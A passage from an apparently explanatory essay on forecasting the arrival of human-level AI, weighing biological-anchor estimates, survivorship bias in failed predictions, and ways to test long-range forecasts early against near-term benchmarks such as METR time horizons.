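Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much a very different machine needs. The anchors do span a huge range, and developers have already passed 10²⁴ operations without producing human-level AI. Moravec's date, also based on a biological comparison, was too early, and Cotra's was probably too late. Such comparisons alone evidently can't predict the date even to within a few decades.

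Still, Cotra's failed forecast was useful because she had stated every assumption. Alexander could find the wrong one and anyone could replace it, which nobody can do with Simon's forecast of twenty years or Aaronson's of a few thousand.

### How far to trust a date

Until human-level AI arrives, any list of failed forecasts will make optimists look worse than sceptics, because a forecast of 1985 or 2010 has had time to fail and a forecast of 2060 has not. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, every forecast of a later date would be wrong too. The long record of premature predictions is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that human-level AI is near, but it doesn't show that people with long timelines are better forecasters.

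The recent run of low forecasts has a similar weakness. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose because the same models improved, so they amount to only a few independent tests. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well in these 18 months, whatever their reasons. The results are good evidence that the panels underestimated the current trend, but weaker evidence about whether it will last until AI reaches human level.

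For these reasons, no forecaster has been reliable enough to justify planning around a single year. Lifland is among the most careful forecasters, and his median moved by about three years after one report. Readers should expect further changes of that size in either direction. The expert panel's forecasts warrant at least as much caution, because its members answered before most of the events of 2026 and had underestimated progress in nearly every area Todd checked.

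Readers can test a distant forecast early if they can work out what it implies about the next year or two. The expert panel, for example, implied that METR's 80% horizon would not reach eight hours until about 2030. The panel's 2050 date will deserve less trust if a model reaches that level in 2027, and more if progress stalls well short of it. A stall would also make *AI 2027* harder to defend.
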